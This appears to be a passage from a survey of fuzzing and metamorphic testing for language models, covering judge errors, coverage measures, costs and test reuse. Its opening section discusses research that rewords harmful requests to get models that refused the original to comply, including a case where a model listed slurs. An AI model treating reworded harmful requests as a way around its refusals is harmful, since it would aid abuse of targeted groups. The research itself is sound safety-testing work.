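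In a sample of 150 tests that had all passed the grammar and fluency checks, 89% kept the harmful intent of the seed, but people found only 66% understandable. Preferring heavily altered texts may have made the tests harder to understand.

#### From 312 failures to 19

Three judge models labelled every reply as a refusal or as compliance, by majority vote. In 312 cases, the target had refused the seed but apparently complied with the altered version. Three researchers read all 312 and agreed that the altered request kept its harmful intent in only 88 cases and lost it in 159. The rest were unclear or left the researchers divided. They then checked the reply wherever the intent was intact or unclear, and found real compliance in 19 cases, or 6.1% of the 312.

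| Last alteration | Failures according to the judges | Confirmed by people |
|---|---|---|
| Swapped social group | 100 | 3 |
| Paraphrase | 95 | 8 |
| Related words | 50 | 4 |
| Deleted adjective or adverb | 33 | 1 |
| Inserted adjective or adverb | 32 | 3 |
| Changed person ("I" or "a person") | 2 | 0 |

Swapping the social group was the most productive alteration by the judges' count but tied for third by the human count, although 19 cases are too few for a reliable ranking. Those 19 cases still contradict six of the nine documented claims about refusals that the seeds could test, so the models did not always behave as described, despite the false alarms.

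Even some confirmed failures are debatable. In one seed, the user asks for the most offensive slurs to use against a racial group. In the altered version, the user asks what slurs "will be used" against a different group. Claude Opus 4.8 listed some and suggested that the list might help with education or content moderation. The researchers counted this as a failure, but in the new wording the user no longer says they want to insult anyone.

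The most useful result for other fuzzers is that people found harmful intent in 89% of a sample of all tests, but in only 28% of a sample of tests that seemed to reveal a failure. A model should answer a request that has lost its harmful intent, so unfair tests are much more likely to look like failures. Based on the published counts, judges flagged roughly 3% of the tests that kept their harmful intent and 60% of those that lost it. So when a paper reports that people found 90% of its altered texts valid, it matters whether they read a sample of all the tests or only of those that seemed to reveal a failure.

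### How a small judging error becomes a large one

Unfair tests account for many of LEST's false alarms, but the judges also made mistakes. The researchers checked 135 replies for compliance and considered 94 non-compliant, although the judges had labelled them all compliant. A majority vote of three judges evidently did not prevent these errors, perhaps because the judges tend to be misled by the same replies.

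When real failures are rare, even an accurate judge reports mostly false alarms, so this doesn't mean that the judges were wrong about 70% of all replies. Suppose a judge catches 90% of real failures and wrongly flags 3% of good replies. The table shows what happens with 3,400 replies from a robust target and from a weak one.

| | Robust target | Weak target |
|---|---|---|
| Real failures | 20 | 1,020 |
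| Real failures flagged | 18 | 918 |
| Good replies flagged | 101 | 71 |
| Flagged replies that are real failures | 15% | 93% |

The same judge's failure reports are mostly correct for the weak target but mostly wrong for the robust one. A judge that worked well for the models of 2024 could therefore be misleading for their successors, even if it were no less accurate. The judge would also understate the difference between the two targets, because it would report 119 failures for the robust one instead of 20.

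A judge's overall accuracy on a standard set of examples is of limited use, because the set may contain many more failures than a real test. People can estimate what share of the flagged replies are real failures by checking a sample of them, but to estimate what the judge misses, they also have to read some of the replies it passed. Moshood and colleagues read only the flagged replies and acknowledge that they may have missed real failures. Their readers also disagreed on some of the flagged cases, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.56, where 0 means agreement at the level expected by chance and 1 means perfect agreement.

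### Would the same input fail again?

LLMs usually generate text partly at random, so the same input can get a good answer on one run and a bad one on the next. Testers can sometimes reduce this randomness by lowering a setting called temperature, but GPT-5.5 doesn't support that setting while its reasoning mode is on.

When a target's answers vary randomly, a fuzzer that makes many attempts can succeed by chance. Suppose a target gives a bad answer 1% of the time however one words the question. A fuzzer that tries 200 versions and stops at the first bad answer will find one with a probability of 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or 87%. It would report a high success rate and record its last alteration as the cause, although the wording had no effect. BASFuzz makes about 200 queries per success against Phi-4. Xiao and colleagues repeated whole experiments, but they do not report rerunning individual successful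 tests or say how much randomness they allowed in the targets' answers.

To separate chance from a robustness failure, a tester can run the seed and the altered text several times each and compare how often they fail. The run in which the fuzzer found the failure shouldn't count, because the fuzzer picked that text for failing. If the seed fails once in ten runs and the altered text eight times, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large in that direction only about 3 times in 1,000. If the seed fails twice and the altered text five times, the figure is about 17 in 100, and the tester needs more runs. When a fuzzer reports hundreds of failures, some flukes will pass this test, so a stricter threshold makes sense.

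Moshood and colleagues reran each of their 312 altered requests four more times, and the target complied again in about 80% of the runs. The comparison is incomplete because they didn't rerun the seeds, and the target might have replied differently to a refused seed on a second attempt.

The 80% also shows that a repeatable result may not be a real failure, since people confirmed only 6% of the 312. If an altered request is harmless, a model should answer it every time, and the oracle will wrongly count the answer as a failure every time. Rerunning a test can rule out chance results, but not this kind of error.

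### How each family is exposed

The main risk with fixed rules is that their metamorphic relations are too broad. A rule that swaps social groups assumes that the request remains equally harmful, and one that replaces a word with a narrower term assumes that the old answer still applies. A wrong assumption affects many texts at once, but the resulting mistakes are fairly easy to find because they follow a pattern. Reading a few dozen tests for each rule should show which rules need repair, and the tester can then correct or discard all the affected results together.

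A neural network that generates new tests usually supplies no expected answers, so the tester depends on a judge. If similar models write the tests and judge the replies, they may miss the same problems. ASTRAL, for example, uses GPT-3.5 for both. A network that paraphrases a seed can keep the seed's answer, but only if the paraphrase is accurate. Because each paraphrase is different, the tester can't find the network's mistakes by reading one rule.

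A search is especially likely to turn up flaws in the oracle. If one alteration in 100 is unfair and the oracle counts it as a failure, 200 random attempts have an 87% chance of including at least one, by the same arithmetic as before. Feedback can make this worse. If changing "vehicle" to "car" lowers the BLEU score, a search keeps the change and builds on it, even if the translation is no worse.

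Stricter limits on the alterations reduce the problem, but a search will tend to find any gaps left in those limits. It is safer to guide the search with an oracle that takes little compute, such as BLEU, confirm the results with a different oracle, and have people read a random sample of the confirmed failures. The second oracle should not share the first one's flaws. For translation, it could compare the output with the altered source text instead of the old reference.

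## What coverage can mean for a language model

Coverage measures how much of a target the tests have exercised. For ordinary software, testers usually count the lines or branches of code that ran. If a banking program has a line that refuses payments larger than the balance, and no test attempts such a payment, that line never runs and the tester can see that it is untested.

A language model puts almost every input through the same matrix multiplications in the same order, and its behaviour depends on the numbers in the matrices. One short sentence can run nearly all of the code, so code coverage is almost useless for judging how thoroughly the model has been tested. It is still worth measuring for the software around the model, such as the code that reads its replies. For the model itself, researchers measure coverage of other things, such as neurons, combinations of features or regions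 of an embedding space.

### Neurons

*DeepXplore* (2017) introduced neuron coverage. A neuron in this sense is a unit of the network that produces one number, its activation, for each input. Neuron coverage is the share of neurons whose activation exceeds a threshold t in at least one test:

neuron coverage = (neurons that exceed t in at least one test) / (all neurons)

Take four neurons and two tests, with invented activations between 0 and 1:

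| Neuron | Test 1 | Test 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| B | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| C | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| D | 0.0 | 0.0 |

With a threshold of 0.5, the first test covers only A (25%), and the two tests together cover A and B (50%). Lowering the threshold to 0.25 raises coverage to 75% without any new test.

*TensorFuzz* (2018) describes two refinements. K-multisection coverage divides the range of activations that each neuron produced during training into k sections and counts the sections that the tests reach. If a neuron's range was 0 to 10 and k is 10, tests that produce activations of 1.2, 1.8 and 7.5 reach two of the ten sections. Boundary coverage checks, for each neuron, whether any test produces an activation below or above its training range, and none of these three tests does.

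Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?*, checked whether test suites with higher coverage find more failures. They modified two standard attacks on image classifiers and self-driving networks by adding a term that evens out the neurons' activations, so that the search for failures also raised coverage. This produced 2,095 test suites for eight networks. Higher coverage was strongly associated with more failures in only 2 of 64 results, and the relationship was negative in 33. The images also tended to look less natural as coverage rose.

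The added term may cause some of the harm, because a search that can alter an image only so far has less room to pursue either of two goals. Harel-Canada and colleagues warn against using neuron coverage as the goal of test generation, though they do not call it useless. *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019) suggests that in earlier work with more favourable results, the search for adversarial inputs probably found the faults, and the high coverage merely came with it.

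### Neuron coverage in language models

Most of that work used images. *Antidote or Placebo?* (Ren, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested seven coverage measures on language models released between 2018 and 2023, including BERT, T5 and Llama 2. With 5,000 ordinary texts, BERT's neuron coverage was already 100% at a threshold of 0.25 and 99.9% at 0.5, so further tests could hardly raise it. Coverage fell to 83% only at a threshold of 0.75.

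Ren and colleagues then added altered texts of two kinds. Some had harmless changes that left the model's answer the same, and others had changes that made it fail. These are the average gains in coverage for models that, like Llama 2, write text one word at a time:

| Measure | Gain from harmless changes (points) | Gain from failures (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Neuron coverage, threshold 0.25 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
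| Neuron coverage, threshold 0.75 | 1.9 | 4.1 |
| K-multisection, 100 sections | 3.8 | 4.2 |
| Boundary coverage | 21.6 | 22.1 |

Failing texts raised coverage only slightly more than harmless ones did. Ren and colleagues report an average difference of 0.32%, while their full table of results implies about 0.23 percentage points. Many of the differences are statistically significant, but they are far too small to help a tester find faults.

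This comparison is slightly unfair to neuron coverage, because a failing test of ordinary software does not have to reach new code either. A fairer test is whether a fuzzer finds more failures when coverage guides it. In the same study, guidance raised the number of failing texts by 4.56% according to the abstract and 3.35% according to the introduction. Either gain is small for a method that has to read the model's internals during every test.

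The measures were better at detecting variety, though a tester can count the classes in a test suite without looking inside the model. BERT's neuron coverage at a threshold of 0.75 was 59% with 2,500 texts from one class, 68% with 5,000 from the same class, and 83% with 5,000 from two classes. In another experiment, the measures ranked three suites correctly by the variety of their texts in 44 of 55 cases (the paper gives the total as 56).

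One of the weaker measures, NLC, uses the variances and covariances of the activations in each layer. Adding tests that resemble the existing ones can lower the variance, so coverage may fall as the suite grows. Coverage for BERT fell from 0.193 to between 0.176 and 0.185 when Ren and colleagues added failing texts. A tester could then raise the score by deleting tests, which a coverage measure should not allow.

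### Safety concepts inside the model

Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RACC*, argue that most neurons have nothing to do with any particular risk, and try to count only what matters for safety. They feed 100 harmful requests to the model and record its hidden states. A statistical method called principal component analysis then finds the 64 directions in which these states vary most. A new request with hidden state h gets a score for each direction v:

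activation = v · (h − μ)

where μ is the average hidden state of the 100 requests. One of the six measures is the share of directions that at least one test activates strongly. Another is the share of pairs of directions that a single test activates together. With four directions, four tests that activate one each would cover all the directions but none of the six pairs. With 64 directions there are 2,016 pairs.

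Wei and colleagues added different kinds of text to a suite of harmful requests. The table shows the average rise in coverage on one benchmark, SorryBench, across three chat models and all the measures of each type.

| Added texts | Five neuron measures | Six concept measures |
|---|---|---|
| More harmful requests | 8.7% | 5.8% |
| Harmful requests that got past the model's safeguards | 9.6% | 7.7% |
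| Reworded copies of existing requests | 7.8% | 1.7% |
| Harmless requests | 21.6% | 0.8% |

According to the neuron measures, the best way to improve a safety test would be to fill it with harmless requests. The concept measures avoid this mistake, and their scores barely rise when requests are reworded, as Wei and colleagues intended. That is a drawback for a robustness test, which is meant to try many wordings of the same request. The concept measures can show whether the seeds include a wide range of harms, but not whether the fuzzer has tried enough ways of expressing them.

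The range also depends on the 100 requests. If none of them concerns fraud, there may be no direction for fraud, and a suite with no fraud requests could still score 100%. Like neuron coverage, the method needs access to the model's internals, so it cannot be used on most commercial products.

### Cells of a feature grid

A tester can also describe the inputs by a list of features and count the combinations, which requires no access to the model. Suppose that requests to a car assistant have three features with three values each. There are 27 combinations, but nine tests are enough to include every pair of values:

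| | No error | Typing error | Missing word |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Polite** | short | medium | long |
| **Neutral** | medium | long | short |
| **Curt** | long | short | medium |

Each cell is one test, so the top left cell is a short, polite request without errors. The three tests on the diagonal from that cell together include every value. All nine tests together include every pair of values, but they would miss a fault that occurs only in long, curt requests with a missing word.

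The number of combinations grows quickly. Sorokin and colleagues give the example of eight features with five values each and five seconds per test. The last row below is theirs, and the others follow from the same assumptions:

| Goal | Combinations to include | Combinations in one test | Minimum number of tests | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every value | 40 | 8 | 5 | 25 seconds |
| Every pair | 700 | 28 | 25 | 2 minutes |
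| Every group of four | 43,750 | 70 | 625 | 52 minutes |
| Every full combination | 390,625 | 1 | 390,625 | 23 days |

The minimums for pairs and groups of four assume that no combination occurs twice, so real suites need more tests. At the same speed, testing all 11.7 million combinations for Sorokin and colleagues' navigation assistant would take nearly two years, and testing the 1.87 billion for their car-control assistant would take about 300 years. ASTRAL can fill its grid only because the grid has 420 cells.

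A grid that looks full may also have untested cells, because some texts written by a neural network do not match the cell they are meant for. Two experts reviewed 50 of the generated navigation requests and judged 93.5% valid on average. If a suite includes each pair only once, a single invalid text leaves many pairs untested.

Nor does covering combinations ensure varied failures, as the 4-wise tests of the open-source car-control assistant showed.

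### Named abilities

CheckList starts from the abilities a task requires, so coverage is the share of those abilities that have a test in the suite. Suppose a program that translates contracts has to handle vocabulary, negation, permissions and duties, amounts, dates and names. A fuzzer that produces 10,000 synonym replacements and checks only word choice covers one of the six abilities, or 17%. Five more test sentences, one for each remaining ability, would bring coverage to 100%.

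An ability such as understanding dates can count as covered after only one test sentence, so the coverage percentage should be reported with the number of tests and the failure rate for each ability. The list of abilities can also be incomplete, as Microsoft's team found when they needed tests for hashtags. But a tester can read the list and notice that an ability is missing, which is much harder with a list of neurons.

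Wei and colleagues' measures partly match this kind of count. The researchers built suites of 100 harmful requests that covered two, five or ten categories of harm, and coverage rose steadily with the number of categories. If the requests already have category labels, counting the labels gives much the same information. The internal measures are more useful for a large, unlabelled collection.

### Spread in an embedding space

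Embedding models map texts with similar meanings to nearby vectors. A tester can measure the average distance between tests, or group them into clusters and count how many clusters a method reaches. Sorokin and colleagues apply the second approach to failures, using one vector to represent each failure's request and reply together.

Besides coverage, which is the share of clusters that a method reaches, they report normalised entropy, which shows how evenly its failures are spread:

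normalised entropy = −(Σ p ln p) / ln K

Here p is the share of failures in each cluster and K is the number of clusters. For 12 failures and four clusters:

| Failures in each cluster | Coverage | Normalised entropy |
|---|---|---|
| 3, 3, 3, 3 | 100% | 1.00 |
| 9, 1, 1, 1 | 100% | 0.60 |
| 6, 6, 0, 0 | 50% | 0.50 |

The top two rows differ in entropy but not in coverage. In the safety tests, STELLAR, the feedback-guided fuzzer that found the most failures, had a normalised entropy of 0.75, compared with 0.87 for random search. Its failures were therefore less evenly spread, and they also reached fewer clusters.

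A coverage of 100% means only that a method found every kind of failure that at least one of the compared methods found. The total leaves out any kind that they all missed. Coverage is also of little use for comparing methods when they all score near the maximum. On BMW's car-control prototype with GPT-4o, for example, every method covered 99% or 100% of the clusters.

*Less is Enough* (2026) argues that clusters of ordinary embeddings only approximate what one wants to count. It instead uses a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks a model's internal state into many features, only a few of which are active at once. A feature counts as covered when its activation passes a threshold. The paper calls this measure exact. That is true by definition for the autoencoder's own features, but they may not match the ways a target fails.

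### A thousand failures with one cause

A fuzzer can have a high success rate but poor coverage. If a translator mishandles one common verb, a fuzzer can insert that verb into 1,000 sentences and report 1,000 failures that a single repair would remove. Grouping the sentences by their embeddings doesn't solve this, because they may be about very different subjects and fall into many clusters. Two failures on similar requests may also share a cluster but have different causes.

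Sorokin and colleagues went further with BMW's car-control prototype running on GPT-5. A language model summarised each potential failure, and an algorithm clustered the summaries together with the test data. A BMW expert with seven years' experience then read 20 tests per cluster and helped to merge related clusters. The methods had averaged about 30 failures per run, so there were probably several hundred in all. They came down to six types, listed here with the most common first:

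| Type | Example |
|---|---|
| Ignored part of the request | adjusted the seat heating but left two lights on |
| Preferred "off" | kept the lights off when the user said to "turn" them |
| Asked an unnecessary question | asked whether to set the cabin to 25°C |
| Did something extra | closed the windows |
| Confirmed something it had not done | claimed to have switched off the headlights |
| Refused a valid request | would not "kill the fan" |

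The expert considered all six types realistic, but some of the examples are weak. In the third, the user said "drop the temperature 25 degrees", which could mean *to* 25 or *by* 25, so the question was sensible. The fourth and fifth have identical replies, and their requests begin with the same words. In the fifth, the user goes on to complain that the windows are open. If both come from the same test, closing the windows was a reasonable response, not something extra.

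These types also describe symptoms more than causes. The prototype might ignore part of a request because of a spelling error or because the request has too many parts, and these would need different repairs. Li and colleagues came closer to causes in their study of research systems by looking for the first mistake that each system never corrected. The most direct check is to repair one fault and rerun all the failures. Those that disappear together probably had the same cause, although retraining a model can also change its behaviour in other ways.

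### How the families compare

No study mentioned here measures all three families on the same target with the same kind of coverage, so the table shows what each family's design makes likely.

| Kind of coverage | Rules and templates | Neural generators | Search from seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature grid | can fill every chosen cell | can attempt every cell, but some texts miss it | leaves cells empty unless the seeds or operators supply them |
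| Named abilities | the ones on the author's list | may include others, which someone then has to identify | mostly the ones that the seeds require |
| Spread in an embedding space | narrow around each template | potentially wide, but may cluster | narrow around each seed |

Rules give the firmest guarantee of coverage, because a program can count the cells and fill the empty ones. That guarantee covers only the features that the rule writer chose. A neural generator can go beyond them, but it may keep returning to a few successful tests if its training does not reward novelty. Asking it for varied tests does not ensure that it produces them, so the tester has to measure how varied its texts are.

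Ren and colleagues' work on variety gives some indirect evidence about search from seeds. They made 5,000 texts by repeatedly making slight changes to a small sample of the originals. BERT's boundary coverage was 32% with these texts and 50% with 5,000 distinct originals. The changes were random, so a guided search might do somewhat better, but small changes of wording can't turn one kind of text into another, such as a film review into a contract.

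A search can still examine the area around each seed thoroughly. BASFuzz, for example, uses nearly all its queries on close variants of its seeds. If its 1,000 seeds are all news items, it may find many faults in how the target handles news. To learn anything about how the target handles medical instructions, the tester would have to add medical seeds, perhaps a few dozen, rather than run 1,000 more queries per news seed.

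## Human work, model calls and time: what each family costs

Queries to the target are only part of what testing costs. People have to write rules or choose seeds, a neural generator may need training, and someone has to read the reported failures. To compare fuzzers, a tester can add up these costs and divide by the number of useful failures:

cost per useful failure = (A + G + Q × p + H) / D

- A is the cost of authoring, meaning the time people spend on rules, templates, features, prompts or seeds.
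- G is the cost of training a neural generator and running it.
- Q is the number of queries to the target, and p is the price of one. If a judge model marks every reply, p includes the judge's call.
- H is the cost of having people check the results.
- D is the number of valid, distinct failures.

D can be far smaller than the number of failures a fuzzer reports. For example, if a fuzzer reports 600 failures, 80% of them are valid, and each underlying fault causes 12 of the valid ones on average, D is only 40.

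### What each family automates

| Step | Rules and templates | Neural generators | Search from seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decide what to test | a person | a person, through a prompt, grid or reward | a person, through the seeds and operators |
| Write the inputs | a program applies a person's rules | a network | a program alters the seeds |
| Supply the expected result | the rule or template | usually a judge model | the seed's label or reference |
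| Choose the next input | nobody, since the batch is fixed | varies by design | a program |
| Check that tests are fair | a person, rule by rule | a person, text by text | a person, text by text |

People do the first and last steps in all three families. Rules need the most human work at the start. If each of MTTM's three annotators spent ten seconds on each of the 2,000 messages behind its rules, the reading would have taken about 17 person-hours.

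People still have to do this work when a language model writes the tests. Sorokin and colleagues reviewed real user requests and consulted BMW's experts to choose the features for their navigation tests. They wrote five example requests for the generator's prompt and had two experts check 50 of the requests it generated. Ten people from BMW then rated 30 replies each to calibrate the judge. For the car-control tests, another eight people labelled 50 exchanges.

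Feedback adds little to the setup work, because random search needs the same features, generator and judge. Once these were in place, the feedback-guided fuzzer STELLAR found a failure about every 80 seconds on the open-source car-control assistant, while random search took nearly five minutes per failure.

BASFuzz needs a reference translation for every seed but otherwise seems almost fully automatic. Xiao and colleagues took their reference translations from a public dataset. A company that wants to test 1,000 of its own contract clauses, at 25 words each, would need 25,000 words of reference translation, which would take a translator ten working days at 2,500 words a day.

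### Time and queries per successful test

Xiao and colleagues report that BASFuzz took 2,164 seconds (83%) less per successful test than MORPHEUS, the tool that changes inflections, and made 591 fewer queries. It took 160 seconds less than ABS, their earlier beam search. These figures imply averages of about 2,610 seconds for MORPHEUS, 600 for ABS and 440 for BASFuzz, so BASFuzz took about a quarter less time than ABS.

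The query count for MORPHEUS is surprisingly high. A word usually has fewer than five forms, so one pass through a 50-word input should take at most 250 queries, even if MORPHEUS could alter every word. Xiao and colleagues attribute the count to "dense candidate sampling", but they also adapted several older fuzzers to work with LLMs, and their version of MORPHEUS may search more than the original.

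Times are harder to compare than query counts. On Phi-4, an ordinary beam search with BASFuzz's replacement words made 217 queries per success and took 506 seconds. The full BASFuzz made 208 queries and took 396 seconds, so the queries fell by 4% but the time fell by 22%. BASFuzz's extra calculations can't explain the faster time, because they add a little time rather than save it. Longer translations or a busier server during the ordinary beam search might explain the difference.

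### The 180-minute limit

Xiao and colleagues limited their comparison to methods that took at most 180 minutes per successful test. This ruled out genetic and swarm searches, which took more than 500 minutes, and the learning-based BAE and BERT-Attack, which took more than 300. They report both figures without a table and don't say which targets or how many seeds the figures come from.

The searches were much faster on older targets. In 2023, Xiao and colleagues tested a BERT classifier on news articles and needed 70 seconds per success with LEAP, 178 with an earlier swarm search and 205 with a genetic search. Five hundred minutes is at least 146 times as long. They noted that queries to the target take up most of the testing time, so a slower target would account for much of the increase. LLMs may also need more queries if they are harder to fool.

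The 300 minutes probably has the same cause. Xiao and colleagues attribute it to running a neural fuzzer and the target LLM together, but BASFuzz does this too, with an embedding model much larger than BERT. It took less than seven minutes per success on Phi-4, including the target's replies, so BERT alone can hardly account for five hours.

A complete BAE attempt on a 40-word input can take 2,040 queries. At 1.9 seconds per query, the average for BASFuzz on Phi-4, that attempt would take 65 minutes. If only one attempt in five succeeded, BAE would average more than 300 minutes per success, including the time spent on failed attempts.

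A fuzzer that uses a neural network to write whole tests can need far fewer queries. ASTRAL sends each of its 1,260 tests to the target once. One version found 56 unsafe replies from Llama 3, or one for every 23 queries. Including the calls to write the tests and judge the replies, it made 68 calls per reported failure. ASTRAL's task is too different from translation for a fair comparison with BASFuzz, but the 300 minutes is clearly a poor guide to learning-based fuzzers in general.

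Time per success also depends on how many queries run at once. BAE could test all 50 candidates for a word together, and any of these fuzzers could work on many seeds in parallel. With enough computing capacity, a method could make the same number of queries and still bring its time per success below the 180-minute limit.

### A budget for one run

In the Czech–English experiment on Phi-4, BASFuzz succeeded on 64.6% of its seeds and took 284 seconds and 149 queries per success. At that rate, 1,000 seeds would produce 646 successes and take about 51 hours and 96,000 queries. Running a prepared set of 1,000 tests takes only 1,000 queries.

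The totals for BASFuzz may be too low, because Xiao and colleagues do not say whether their averages include the queries spent on failed seeds. A failed seed uses many queries because the search continues until it runs out of words. With 20 alterable words, ten replacements for each and a beam width of two, a failed seed would take about 400 queries. At that rate, the 354 failed seeds would add about 142,000 queries to the totals if the averages exclude them.

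For a commercial target, the tester pays by the token. *SeedAIchemy* (2025), a paper on using LLMs to collect seeds before ordinary fuzzing begins, lists OpenAI's GPT-4.1 prices at the time as $2 per million input tokens and $8 per million output tokens. At these prices, a query with 80 input and 50 output tokens costs $0.00056. The table assumes that GPT-4.1 would need as many queries as Phi-4 and reply at the same speed.

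| Run | Queries | Time, one query at a time | Cost at 2025 prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prepared set of 1,000 tests | 1,000 | 32 minutes | $0.56 |
| BASFuzz, if the averages include failed seeds | 96,000 | 51 hours | $54 |
| BASFuzz, if they do not | 238,000 | 126 hours | $133 |

These prices date from 2025, so a new estimate should use current ones. Reasoning also raises the cost. If the target wrote 1,000 tokens of reasoning before each translation, the $54 would become about $820. *MR-Coupler* (2026), which has LLMs write metamorphic tests for program code, cost $0.10 per tested method with DeepSeek-V3.1 and $0.40 with the reasoning version, which used 38% more tokens at a higher price per token.

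Reading the results can easily cost more than producing them. At two minutes each, 646 reported failures take 21.5 hours to read, or about $860 at $40 an hour. Halving the reading would save $430, compared with $27 for halving the queries. False alarms raise the cost of each confirmed failure. In the LEST experiment on harmful requests, three people each read 312 reported failures to confirm 19. At the same pace, each confirmed failure would have taken about 1.6 hours of human work.

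A prepared test set needs fewer queries per success than BASFuzz's 149 as long as more than about 0.7% of its tests fail. BASFuzz's search becomes worthwhile when a target passes nearly all the prepared tests, provided the search doesn't then need many more queries. For a single run, the cost of writing new rules can make the prepared set more expensive than BASFuzz. A week of writing costs $1,600 at the same hourly rate, which is more than BASFuzz's queries and the reading combined.

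### What recent projects have spent

Several papers from 2025 and 2026 report the cost of using LLMs to help test ordinary software. *PILOT* (2025) prompts an LLM repeatedly while fuzzing command-line programs. *May the Feedback Be with You!* (2025) describes FUEL, which tests deep-learning frameworks and uses an LLM to analyse the feedback in every round.

| Paper | Reported LLM cost |
|---|---|
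| *SeedAIchemy* | about $0.06 per collection of seeds |
| *MR-Coupler* | $0.09 to $0.40 per tested method |
| *PILOT* | $15.16 per program on average |
| *May the Feedback Be with You!* | $40.89 in total, or about $0.39 per bug |

Using an LLM once at the start is much cheaper than using it in every round. With *SeedAIchemy*'s seeds, which cost a few cents, the fuzzers triggered an average of 33.9 bugs, compared with 19.9 with a naive set of seeds. FUEL needs about 24 seconds per round, largely because its LLM has to process so much feedback. *PILOT* used 4.6 million input tokens per program but only 90,000 output tokens. Its costs match prices of $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens, so input made up about 91% of the bill, and shortening the prompts would save more than shortening the replies.

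These sums leave out the researchers' time. They also come from ordinary software, where a failure is usually easier to confirm than a bad translation.

For language software, Sorokin and colleagues report time instead of money. Their first study of STELLAR ran 234,000 tests in just over 24 days, or about nine seconds per test, of which the judge took one to two. BMW's test engineers considered three hours a reasonable length for a preliminary test of a whole system. The follow-up study took 48 days. They say it included more than a million tests, but their figure of about 900 per run gives only around 520,000. They left out Claude and Gemini models because of the testing budget.

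*Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, notes that some methods need several LLM calls per test, repeated runs and human review of the metamorphic relations. To reduce the cost, it suggests smaller local models, batching, sampling and caching replies for reuse. *Search-based Selection of Metamorphic Relations for Optimized Robustness Testing* reports 1.2 GB of cached LLM output from 600 texts. Caching saves money when a search returns to the same input, but a stored reply can't show whether the target would fail again.

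### Reusing tests on another model

A developer who tests 12 monthly releases with BASFuzz, at 96,000 queries each, would make about 1.15 million queries. Running a prepared set of 1,000 tests on every release would take 12,000 queries, and the work of writing the tests would be spread over the year, though they may become outdated. The developer could also save BASFuzz's 646 successful tests from the first release and rerun them on the other 11, which would take about 103,000 queries in total. How well this works depends on how many of the old tests still cause failures.

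Xiao and colleagues measured this by running tests made for Phi-4 on Llama 3 70B, and vice versa. They don't say what their percentages are taken over, but it is most likely the successful tests only. If they were percentages of all 1,000 seeds, the Czech tests made for Phi-4 would have caused 900 failures on Llama 3, more than the 795 caused by a search aimed directly at Llama 3.

The fourth column below assumes that the reported figures are shares of successful tests and converts them into shares of all seeds.

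| Tests made for → run on | Language | Reported transfer | As a share of all seeds | Direct search on the second model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 → Llama 3 | Czech | 90.0% | 58% | 79.5% |
| Phi-4 → Llama 3 | German | 83.9% | 61% | 90.3% |
| Phi-4 → Llama 3 | Russian | 87.4% | 61% | 89.1% |
| Llama 3 → Phi-4 | Czech | 66.1% | 53% | 64.6% |
| Llama 3 → Phi-4 | German | 50.7% | 46% | 72.7% |
| Llama 3 → Phi-4 | Russian | 49.1% | 44% | 69.9% |

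Converted to a share of seeds, BASFuzz's transferred tests succeeded on Llama 3 about 60% of the time, compared with 83% for MORPHEUS when it attacked Llama 3 directly. Xiao and colleagues report BASFuzz as 4 points ahead because they compare MORPHEUS's share of seeds with the transferred tests' average success rate of 87.1%, which is calculated on a different basis.

The LEAP paper doesn't give a denominator for its transfer rates either. Xiao and colleagues report that, on film reviews, LEAP succeeded 92.2% of the time against BERT and 65.6% when they moved the tests to DistilBERT. For PRUTHI, a fuzzer that makes spelling errors, the figures were 13.4% and 8.4%. These transfer rates look like shares of all seeds, in which case 71% of LEAP's successful tests and 63% of PRUTHI's also worked on DistilBERT. The two papers' transfer rates may therefore not be comparable.

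Reusing tests takes far fewer queries than a direct search, even though it would find failures for only 58% of seeds. Rerunning the 646 Czech tests on Llama 3 would take 646 queries and produce about 581 failures. A direct search would find 795 failures but need about 118,000 queries, or 149 per failure. Some of the transferred failures may be false alarms caused by outdated reference translations.

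Saved tests are less useful for comparing models. Phi-4 has already failed every successful test made for it, so on the Czech set Phi-4 would score 100% failures and Llama 3 90%. Phi-4 would look weaker, although direct searches succeeded less often against it. The same bias makes a new release look better than the old one, because some of the old failures may have been due to chance. Rerunning the saved tests on both releases would correct for chance failures but still miss any new faults.

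Testers can also save money on an expensive model by running the search on a small local model and sending only the successful tests to the expensive one. Tests found on Phi-4 transferred well to the larger Llama 3, but Phi-4 was also the more robust of the two. Tests that defeat the more robust model will tend to defeat the weaker one too, which may explain why transfer from Llama 3 to Phi-4 was much poorer. If the expensive model is the more robust one, the savings may be smaller. A trial with 100 seeds would give a rough estimate of the savings before the tester pays for a full search.
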